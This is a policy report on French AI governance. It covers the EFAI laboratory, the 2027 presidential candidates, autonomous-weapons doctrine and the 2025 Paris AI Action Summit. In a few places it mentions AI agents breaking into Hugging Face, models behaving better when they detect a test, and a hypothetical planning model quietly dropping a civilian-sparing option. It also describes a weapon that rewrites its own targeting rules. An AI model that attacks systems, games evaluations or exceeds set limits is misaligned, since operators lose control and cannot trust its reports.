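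Théodore Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputed the talk of a kill switch. He argued that the order might reflect a real cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response, but that nobody should take it for a deliberate move against Europe. The order's breadth supports his view, since Americans also lost access once Anthropic shut the models down. But a hospital that loses access to a foreign model it depends on has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to harm it, so his argument eases concerns about American motives more than concerns about European dependence.

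With the order, a government had decided that two models might be too easy to misuse and had stopped their distribution within days, which the talk of sovereignty tended to hide. People who worry about catastrophic risk have long asked for governments to have this power. But only one government had it, and that government did not have to explain its evidence to the countries it cut off. A European body that could test the same models might have told French ministers whether Washington's fear was justified.

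### EFAI and a European laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée. It said EFAI would combine public computing capacity with private investment. The EFAI laboratory will be a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

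EFAI seems to have grown out of a Franco-German plan from November 2025 for a "European Frontier AI Initiative". In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations supported the plan, arguing that a non-profit laboratory could escape the pressure to "release or perish" and work on models that people can understand and control. It wanted the laboratory to focus on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), robustness and human agency. The launch was due in early 2026, so the project will be more than a year late when the laboratory opens.

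Funding is a more serious problem than the delay. CFG cited an Epoch AI estimate that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models, and said the cost was growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. Private commitments to EFAI average €160 million a year. Public computing time will add to this, but EFAI can hardly keep up with the leading companies by copying them. It would have to find cheaper methods or work on problems that those companies neglect.

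MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that the planned laboratory's early priorities included reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots, and "world models" (which predict how an environment will change). Researchers could study all of these with safety in mind, but these abilities would also make a loss of control more serious. The list alone therefore doesn't show that the laboratory will prioritize reliability over capability.

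At the launch, three weeks after the Paris Call, Macron said that Europeans "can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML promised to develop European computing capacity, and six other large companies, including Airbus and Siemens, joined them in a programme of industrial projects. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified the effort by noting that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

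### What do the 2027 candidates want?

Five people hoping to succeed Macron as president in 2027 debated AI on the news channel BFMTV on 4 December 2026. All of them wanted France to adopt "sovereign" AI, but they disagreed about taxing AI and about EU digital rules (Loupia, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, 2026). They also agreed that France had to prepare for economic and social upheaval (Euronews, *France's AI crossroads*, 2026).

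Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026) gives the fullest account of their positions:

| Candidate | Sovereignty | Money and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | France first; public contracts for French companies | A sovereign fund from private savings; exemptions from the GDPR and the AI Act |
| Bruno Retailleau (right) | France first | Lighter rules and the same exemptions |
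| Édouard Philippe (centre-right) | European cooperation through practical partnerships between states | Simpler rules that keep the essential protections |
| Gabriel Attal (centre) | A European single market | €200 billion of public and private money over ten years |
| Raphaël Glucksmann (centre-left) | A European single market | A European fund; profits from automation to pay for social protection |

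Attal and Glucksmann warned that France could become a digital colony, a term close to the one Villani used in 2018. Le Pen thought waiting for EU consensus would slow France down. But a France-only market would be much smaller than the EU's, and a company that sold only to the French state would struggle to pay for frontier models.

The exemptions that Le Pen and Retailleau want would matter most for safety. A French president cannot grant them alone, because the AI Act and the GDPR apply directly in every member state. France would have to either break the law or persuade other governments and the European Parliament to change it. Retailleau and Le Pen justified the exemptions as a way to encourage innovation, much as the three governments had justified their paper in 2023. If the exemptions covered the duties for systemic risk, Mistral would no longer have to test its largest models. Neither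 would the American companies that sell theirs in France, unless the law treated foreign companies differently.

### Would a French frontier model make anyone safer?

Supporters of national capacity can argue that a state cannot judge what it doesn't know how to build. People who have trained large models know where problems arise and which of a company's results look suspicious. Running thousands of tests requires powerful computers, and studying how a model works inside also requires its weights. A European laboratory could provide all of this without an American company's permission.

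However, much of that argument supports training experts and buying computers, and very little of it requires a national champion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models without a model of its own to sell, but it needed OpenAI to give it access. A French frontier model would not give INESIA access to American models, which are currently more dangerous to leave untested.

The AI Act helps more with this because it lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models sold in the EU. But an American company could not easily obey both that demand and an export order like the one of June 2026. In that case, Europe would have to rely on its own experts and the models it could still examine, which is the best safety argument for projects like EFAI.

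The counterargument is that another developer adds pressure to a race. Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, two of the Oxford researchers whose warnings OPECST found unpersuasive in 2017, modelled such a race with Carl Shulman in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance of disaster falls as the winner's level of care rises.

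Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.9 and its only rival has a skill of 0.5 and takes no care. The leader can take a care level of almost 0.4 and still win, which leaves about a 60% chance of disaster. If a careless newcomer with a skill of 0.8 joins, the leader must keep its care level to about 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. If the newcomer's skill is 0.3, the chance stays at about 60%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the disagreement depends on how close the European laboratory would come to the leaders.

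Mistral is currently too far behind OpenAI and Anthropic to give them much reason to test less, so the fear that France is speeding up the global race looks exaggerated for now. A much stronger European laboratory would put more pressure on them to cut testing, and it would have to be careful enough itself to make up for that. CFG's proposal for a non-profit is meant to address this problem, though a non-profit can also race if the governments that fund it talk about winning.

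So far, Mistral has had a clearer effect on French policy than on its competitors. It gave the government a reason to oppose mandatory testing in 2023, two years before France had an institute that could do any testing. EFAI could have the same effect, because governments with a stake in a developer's success may hesitate to regulate it. The founders have until the laboratory opens in 2027 to decide whether outsiders will test its models before release and who can block a release.

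## How much control over weapons does France want humans to keep?

French governments want a commander to decide when and where the armed forces may kill, but they allow a weapon to choose and hit targets by itself within limits the commander has set. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, presented this position in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019 (Parly, 2019, *Intelligence artificielle et défense*).

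Parly (2019), in *How AI figures into operational superiority*, restated the promise in English that December, saying that "France refuses to entrust the decision of life or death to a machine" that acts fully autonomously and escapes any form of human control. This rules out much less than a refusal to entrust the decision to any machine would.

Parly set three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and commanders who always remain responsible. She also promised €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 and a permanent ethics committee. She worried about practical failures, such as sticky tape confusing a system or an enemy tampering with training data. She mentioned the end of the human species only as one of the fantasies AI inspired, alongside immortality.

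The ministry published its AI strategy that September in a report by Task Force IA (2019). The ministry expected AI to help the armed forces understand a situation and act faster than the enemy, protect soldiers, and distinguish combatants from civilians more reliably.

### Where the ethics committee drew the line

Parly's Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) had 18 members, including retired generals, lawyers, researchers and a neurologist. Its opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), distinguishes two kinds of lethal weapon.

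A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, especially its rules for attacking targets, beyond the limits people set. It can then act on the new rules without a commander assessing the situation. With a partially autonomous weapon, a commander first assesses the situation and then assigns the weapon tasks for a limited time and area, which can include identifying and firing at a target. Technical safeguards must stop the weapon from exceeding its limits.

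The committee wanted France never to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces. It also argued that nobody could be sure they would comply with the laws of war, and that using them would offend soldiers' honour and dignity. It still wanted research to continue, so that France could defend itself if an enemy used such weapons. According to ActuIA, the ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export them.

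It accepted partially autonomous weapons under five conditions:

- Command: commanders set the goal, area, time limit and rules of engagement for every mission, and only they can change the goal or cancel the mission.
- Risk control: specialists test the weapon before it enters service and throughout its life, and the forces report what goes wrong.
- Compliance: lawyers check the weapon against international law from design to use, and again after major changes.
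- Knowledge: soldiers, commanders and political leaders learn what the weapon can do and where it fails.
- Confidence: engineers certify the critical functions, France keeps control of the key technology, and everyone's responsibilities are on record.

The committee also warned that leaders might use force too readily if no French soldier was at risk, and that faster weapons could escalate a conflict.

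### A missile defence with twelve seconds to act

The committee gave Phalanx, a gun system that defends American warships, as its example of a weapon that already selects and destroys targets without human intervention. Suppose a French frigate has a similar system, and its radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away flying at five times the speed of sound. The missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so it would reach the ship in about 12 seconds. If a sailor took ten seconds to check the screen and confirm the target, the gun would have about two seconds to stop the missile.

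The captain could deal with this in advance. On entering a dangerous strait, she judges an attack likely and switches the system to automatic for two hours, but only against objects that approach the ship above a certain speed. The system then fires without anyone approving each shot. Under the committee's definition it is partially autonomous, and France can use it if it meets the five conditions.

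Now suppose the system learns during the voyage that slow aircraft often appear before an attack, and adds them to its targets. It has changed its own rules and become fully autonomous. To include slow aircraft, the captain has to approve the new limits herself, however urgent the situation.

If the gun destroys an airliner, investigators have to work out whether to blame the captain, the officers who wrote the doctrine or the engineers who knew of a flaw. The committee admitted that this would be harder than if a person had ordered each shot. But a person's order is not always much of a safeguard. In 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its American crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

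The committee also acknowledged that commanders might occasionally gain an advantage by letting a weapon exceed its limits, so it wanted technical or organisational safeguards to help enforce them. In *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), it accepted more automation in intense combat, such as an attack by more drones than a crew could handle, and wanted commanders to be able to adjust the level of automation. This is realistic, but people may have the least control during the most intense fighting.

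### The two-tier proposal at the UN

France put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda in 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At first it preferred a political declaration on human control because it thought a treaty banning the weapons would be hard to achieve, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*.

In 2021, France and Germany proposed a two-tier approach. Governments would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions through measures such as legal reviews, training, and limits on where and for how long a weapon could operate. The two tiers are close to the ethics committee's distinction. The frigate's gun would be in the regulated tier.

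Campaigners object that the ban would cover weapons nobody has. The ethics committee noted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and a 2020 report to the Assemblée nationale found that they were of no operational interest to the armed forces. France would therefore lose very little by giving them up. However, governments used the same convention in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the ban was easier to agree because few armies depended on them.

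The disagreement is largely about definitions. In their 2020 report, two deputies defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack a target alone in a changing environment. The frigate's gun arguably meets that definition. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, used the Red Cross's definition, which is also broad. The Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. Under the Franco-German plan, an army could still send a drone to find and kill fighters in a fixed area for an hour, if it followed the second-tier rules.

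Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the ethics committee when it wrote the 2021 opinion, made a different criticism in *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022). He argued that the ethics of weapons concentrates too much on the weapon itself, when ordinary rifles, grenades and machetes kill far more people. This is a good reason to judge how armies use weapons, but the weapon itself also matters when it changes its own rules.

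Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) explained beforehand that the convention's 128 member states would have to decide in November 2026 whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for a binding text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to American and Russian opposition. Experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether to make them binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

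France voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The first called for a report and the second for consultations, so France could support both without giving up any weapon. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, argued in 2019 that only the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce a universal and effective agreement. The convention works by consensus, which keeps the main military powers in the talks but lets any of them block a treaty.

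### Nuclear weapons and the Paris declaration

In France, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American government repeated this wording in a February 2023 declaration on military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The United States removed the nuclear clause before France and other countries endorsed a revised version that November, but the 2022 promise still stood.

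The word "informing" matters because a president can keep full authority and still act on a false warning. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. An AI system combining satellite and radar data might make such errors rarer, but an officer would find it harder to check the result in a few minutes. The three governments did not explain how much of the analysis a machine could do.

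France also used the February 2025 Paris summit to gather support for human control of conventional weapons. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civil uses, so France promoted a separate text, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. Later that month, the European Union (2025) reported that 27 countries had endorsed the declaration. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale later cited it as a commitment by France and about thirty countries. The declaration is not a treaty, and the United States, China and Russia did not sign it.

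### What the defence AI agency builds

The ministry created AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024 to keep the technology under French control. Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the agency that March and promised it about €300 million a year, three times what Parly had promised for military AI in 2019. In December 2025, the ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral AI that gives the armed forces access to the company's models, with AMIAD in charge.

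The ethics committee's 2025 opinion describes several early AMIAD systems. One sorts underwater recordings so the navy's sonar analysts can concentrate on the important sounds. Another, DeMAIA, analyses video from the six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red box around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. Others translate speech without a network connection, identify spare parts from a photograph and detect deepfakes.

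A person still decides what to do with the results of all these systems. But the committee's list of possible uses is broader, and includes help with targeting "or even targeting" itself. France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a submission to the UN, also stresses that military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has noted that international debate has widened in the same way since 2023. A commander who relies on AI for intelligence, planning and a list of targets may give every order personally and still depend on the machine for most of the judgment.

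### Does human authority prevent loss of control?

French defence specialists knew about the risk of losing control early on. In a study for the French think tank Ifri, Noël discussed both that risk and the longer-term possibility of a truly autonomous "strong AI". The ethics committee warned in 2021 that research could drift towards weapons that escaped human control, and that a weapon that kept learning during a mission might behave in unexpected ways. It suggested permanent communication with the weapon, a way to interrupt its mission, and self-destruction if the link failed. It also doubted that a person could take over in every emergency, because people come to trust automation and stop questioning it.

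But the committee assumed that a machine "does not set its own rules", because humans write its programs. This is a reasonable description of a missile defence with fixed criteria. It is less accurate for a large neural network, which learns its rules from data. The developers remain responsible for the network, as the committee insisted, but that does not mean they can control what it does.

Suppose an officer asks a model for three ways to capture a bridge. The model has learned in training to favour plans that score well in simulations, so it leaves out a slower plan that would spare more civilians. The officer studies the three options and authorises one. A human has made the decision and the chain of command is intact, but the model has still influenced the result. The 2021 opinion excluded planning aids because they are not weapons. The 2025 opinion covers them, and requires testing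 and officers who feel free to disagree. These requirements help protect against errors, but officers cannot object to an omission that nobody has noticed, and testing may miss the problem because some models behave better when they detect a test. In 2025 the committee mainly discussed the risks of unreliable systems, bad data, cyberattacks and human misuse, rather than the risk of a capable model pursuing the wrong goal.

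Some of the military rules would still help with such a model. In 2021, the committee recommended that weapons be unable to assign each other missions beyond their original limits without a commander's approval. A similar rule for software agents would address part of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. French weapons doctrine would not have applied to that attack because no weapon was involved.

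The EU AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from an international summit on military AI in Spain, warns that advances such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. For purely military systems, the French ministry would have to develop those methods and decide when a model had failed.

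## What did the 2025 Paris summit change?

The declaration on weapons came out of a much larger event, the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety was part of one of the summit's five themes, after being the main subject at the Bletchley summit and one of three at the Seoul summit. Macron announced €109 billion of investment. Fifty-eight countries backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

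### Why "safety" became "action"

The French government had chosen the new name by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul used it. It was therefore not a concession to Donald Trump, who won the American presidency that November.

*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) traced the change to the government's AI Commission. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, was now organising the summit as Macron's special envoy. The Commission suspected that talk of extreme risk helped justify rules that kept newcomers out of a market American companies already dominated. It objected, for example, to an American order that made cloud companies report foreigners who trained powerful models. The Commission saw this as a way to slow down and spy on foreign developers, although American developers had to report to their government too.

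This suspicion is partly justified, because a new rule burdens a small company more than a large one. But lawmakers can spare small developers, as they did when they set the AI Act's threshold far above Mistral's 2023 models. The suspicion is therefore a better reason to design safety rules with small companies in mind than to avoid discussing them.

Bouverot gave a simpler explanation in a podcast interview quoted shortly before the summit in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discourages people from taking the initiative. After two summits, the organisers also wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". But the ministers in Seoul had promised to develop thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and agreeing on those thresholds in Paris would also have counted as action.

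The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the five themes:

- Public-interest AI: shared data, open models and other tools that any country could reuse.
- The future of work: tracking what AI does to jobs, and getting employers and unions to negotiate over it.
- Innovation and culture: faster adoption of AI, with respect for copyright and payment for creators.
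- Trusted AI: safety, cybersecurity and disinformation.
- Global governance: coordinating the many existing international initiatives.

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective governance that includes more countries. Preventing a catastrophe is not one of the objectives. The environment was a concern throughout. The Presidency cited a forecast that AI would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called this unsustainable. In the same document, it promoted France's nuclear electricity to companies looking for somewhere to build data centres.

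France asked India to co-chair the summit. Indian officials joined all five preparatory groups and co-led the governance group with French officials. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, that group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. The Presidency justified this effort by noting that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none.

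The event was also much bigger than earlier summits. The British capped attendance at Bletchley at 100, whereas more than 1,000 people came to Paris from over 100 countries, according to CSIS. The surrounding programme included a scientific conference, a weekend of AI art open to the public and a business day at Station F, a start-up campus. CSIS judged that the size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors.

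### What did the €109 billion consist of?

Macron gave the total in a television interview on 9 February, the day before the summit opened, and confirmed it in a speech at the end of the first day. In the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he described it as foreign and French private investment in data centres and partnerships with French companies. He told investors that France had 35 sites ready and had exported about 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He contrasted Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill" for oil with France's "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to approve data centres as urgently as the state had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral.

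Two foreign investors accounted for between 46% and 64% of the money. The United Arab Emirates was expected to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a data-centre campus, and the Canadian firm Brookfield another €20 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Summit*. Much of the new computing power would therefore be in France but not belong to French companies, which serves only one of the aims that French politicians call sovereignty.

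Macron said that the French total matched recent American announcements relative to the size of the two countries. The month before, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years in a country with five times France's population, so his claim is roughly right. But the comparison also depends on how quickly the money arrives. The American analyst Wildeford (2025) pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that nobody had made clear how many years the French total covered or how investors would spend it.

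The public-interest projects were much smaller. Current AI, a new foundation, started with $400 million, less than half a percent of the investment total. Wildeford reported that it might grow to more than $2 billion and described its purpose as helping lower-income countries use AI. The French Presidency had wanted something broader, an incubator whose datasets and open tools would make every country less dependent on a few companies.

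France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reported 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use, according to Climate Action, and governments planned a network of observatories to collect data on jobs.

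Wildeford thought the attention to energy was misplaced, because one ChatGPT query uses about as much as two minutes of YouTube. That comparison is about individual use, but the coalition was concerned with the total demand of data centres, which Macron had just given a speech trying to increase. The lack of obligations was a greater weakness. CSIS found few concrete actions in the final statement and no substantial commitments on the environment.

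### How did the statement differ from Bletchley's?

The version of the summit declaration that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ because the Élysée let governments join late, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day. Climate Action later counted 61 countries.

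The EU Council sent its members the AI Action Summit statement on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so the leaders did not have to work out the wording in Paris. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months before the summit, and comparing the two texts shows how far French diplomacy had moved.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
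| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No equivalent |
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | No equivalent |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No equivalent |
| Fields of concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | "information integrity" |
| What is urgent | Understanding the risks and how to address them | Narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity |
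| Duties of developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Signatories "note the voluntary commitments" of earlier summits |
| Research | An international network on frontier AI safety | Observatories on energy and jobs; a UN scientific panel on AI |
| Market power | No equivalent | "avoiding market concentration" |
| AI's own energy use | No equivalent | A priority, with an observatory |

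The word "risk" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley text and once in the Paris text, where the signatories promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information. They still wrote that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The Australian Department of Industry accordingly presented the Paris statement as building on the two earlier declarations. France withdrew nothing it had signed at Bletchley, but the summit it hosted did not take any of it further.

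The Bletchley Declaration included a paragraph on frontier models even though it also covered human rights, privacy, bias, inclusion and the gap between rich and poor countries. The Paris signatories could have added jobs, energy and market power without dropping that paragraph.

### Where safety survived

The summit officially covered safety under the theme of trusted AI. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, led this theme, and the work leaned towards cybersecurity. In *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), ANSSI announced the results of several months of research with French and foreign partners on AI and cybersecurity. The organisers also planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would practise handling attacks involving AI systems. This was useful preparation for misuse and for attacks on AI,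 but much less useful for dealing with a model that evades its operators.

The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared just before the summit. About 100 experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, following the decision at Bletchley, and France was one of about 30 countries that supported the work. According to Wildeford, the 298-page report covers evidence that AI could help people hack computers or carry out biological attacks, and the possibility that AI could permanently escape human control. The experts could not say whether progress would be slow or extremely fast, and found that methods for managing the risks were still immature.

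The French Presidency's argument for moving on from this research was that the Bletchley summit had started work towards a scientific consensus, and that the time had come for technical solutions and common standards. That would have been a sensible next step if the consensus had shaped the solutions, but Wildeford complained that the organisers left the report to a side event and ignored it.

About 100 side events took place over roughly ten days, and several dealt with loss of human control. Bengio spoke at many of them. CSIS thought the summit felt like two summits, one for companies and investors looking for business and a lively one for everybody else. France announced INESIA, its own evaluation institute, a few days before the leaders arrived, and China set up a comparable body around the same time.

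In Seoul, companies had also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Anthropic had published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by the Seoul meeting. According to Wildeford, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI released new ones before Paris. He could find none from Mistral, France's leading AI company, and nobody seemed to object.

The Presidency had said the summit would review these promises. It was a good moment to ask the companies publicly how they had set their limits and who would check them. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the event, and they used it to show new products. Mistral agreed to the EU's code of practice five months later, once it had a legal reason to. This suggests that pressure from the host might have helped earlier.

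### Why did the United States refuse?

Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give an official reason, so Vice-President JD Vance's speech on 11 February is the best guide to its thinking.

In his speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and other countries to buy it. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online content. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would make workers more productive without replacing them. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

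Vance did not dismiss the subject entirely, adding that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But he argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. The French AI Commission had also suspected that such rules might protect the companies asking for them. Wildeford replied that the big technology companies mostly lobbied against regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted it for protection.

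The Paris statement contained no new rules and very little about safety, but CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The text supports this account. The signatories endorsed UN talks on AI governance, called for attention to gender equality and wanted to avoid market concentration, which in 2025 mostly meant the power of American companies.

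France may have hoped that talking less about danger would keep American support, but under President Trump the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusion. It had signed an earlier declaration on catastrophic harm under President Biden.

### Why did Britain refuse?

The British government did give reasons, which were different. A spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated both points in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

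Many people suspected that Britain was following the Americans. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it would make working with American partners easier. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

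His puzzlement is understandable, since the government objected to what the statement left out. The British were right that it never mentioned national security and that it dropped the concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology they had helped put into the Bletchley text. But these omissions were a weak reason to reject a statement Britain mostly agreed with, and it could have signed and published its reservations. The government may well have refused partly to avoid a quarrel with Washington, though the public evidence doesn't settle this.

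The British government cited national security when it refused to sign the summit statement, and within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. National security covers attacks by criminals and hostile states more naturally than it covers a misaligned model, so the refusal was not simply a protest on behalf of AI safety as researchers use the term. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought refusing would damage Britain's credibility as a leader in safe AI. Wildeford was glad that both Britain and the United States had refused, because he thought the statement was about the wrong problems.

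### Did safety lose a year?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Anthropic published. He thought that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems could resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, on security risks and on economic disruption. On security, he asked governments to force companies to be open about their safety plans, and to help outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.

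Amodei's first demand suits an American company with Chinese competitors. The second is more persuasive because it would impose duties on Anthropic itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further and urged countries not to sign the statement, according to CSIS.

Wildeford thought only a summit could make caution less risky for both companies and governments. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival, and a government that acts alone may drive developers elsewhere. These risks shrink if governments agree on the danger and tell all the companies what they expect. Bletchley had started this process with a shared description of the risks, and Seoul had added a set of promises. The next step was to make the promises precise enough for outsiders to check, but in Wildeford's view, Paris didn't take "a single step in this direction".

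Other critics meant something else by "missed opportunity". The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green used the phrase in the subtitle of *The Paris AI Summit*, but they welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. So the wide disappointment with the summit doesn't show that many people wanted more discussion of catastrophe.

Events since then have mostly strengthened Amodei's and Wildeford's case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a French-founded company that the Presidency's press kit had listed among France's AI champions. In November 2026, the Paris Call put misuse and loss of control back into a French-led text, 21 months after the summit statement left them out.

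"A lost year" is still too strong for safety policy as a whole. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, and companies kept revising their safety frameworks. Probably no French host could have persuaded the Trump administration to accept common thresholds in its first month in office, either. But France could have put the safety report in front of the leaders and asked Mistral for its framework without American agreement.

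### Did the wider agenda bring in more countries?

The best defence of the summit is that rules for a global technology need support from more than a small group of rich countries. Pouget observed in 2024 that many governments worry most about missing out on AI's benefits, so they are more likely to attend a meeting about access than one about distant dangers. A government that joins for help with data and computing power may also stay for the discussion of risk. China signed in Paris, although it had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, an otherwise critical account by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, credited the summit with making AI's sustainability a lasting subject of international politics.

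The list of signatories is less impressive than it first looks. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list, 35 had not joined the Bletchley Declaration, but 21 of those belong to the European Union, which had signed at Bletchley as a body. The other 14 include several developing countries, such as Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. The African Union Commission also signed, and it speaks for a continent that had only three signatories at Bletchley. Six of the original 28 countries were missing. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were among them, as were the United States and Britain, which had done most to start the summits. The United States is also home to most of the leading developers.

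It is also unclear how much the new signatories had agreed to. They reaffirmed a plan for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both of which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. But governments had already committed to the plan at the UN in September 2024, so the summit deserves only some of the credit. CSIS reported that some European officials were so unimpressed that they considered asking for an end to the summits, though India hosted the next one in 2026.

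The argument about access has held up better. In Paris, the French Presidency warned that countries without their own technology would depend on a few private companies. Sixteen months later, the American export order on Anthropic's models showed that dependence. The US government issued the order because it feared misuse, a risk that the countries in Paris had left out of their statement.

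## Who in France warned of catastrophe, and who dismissed it?

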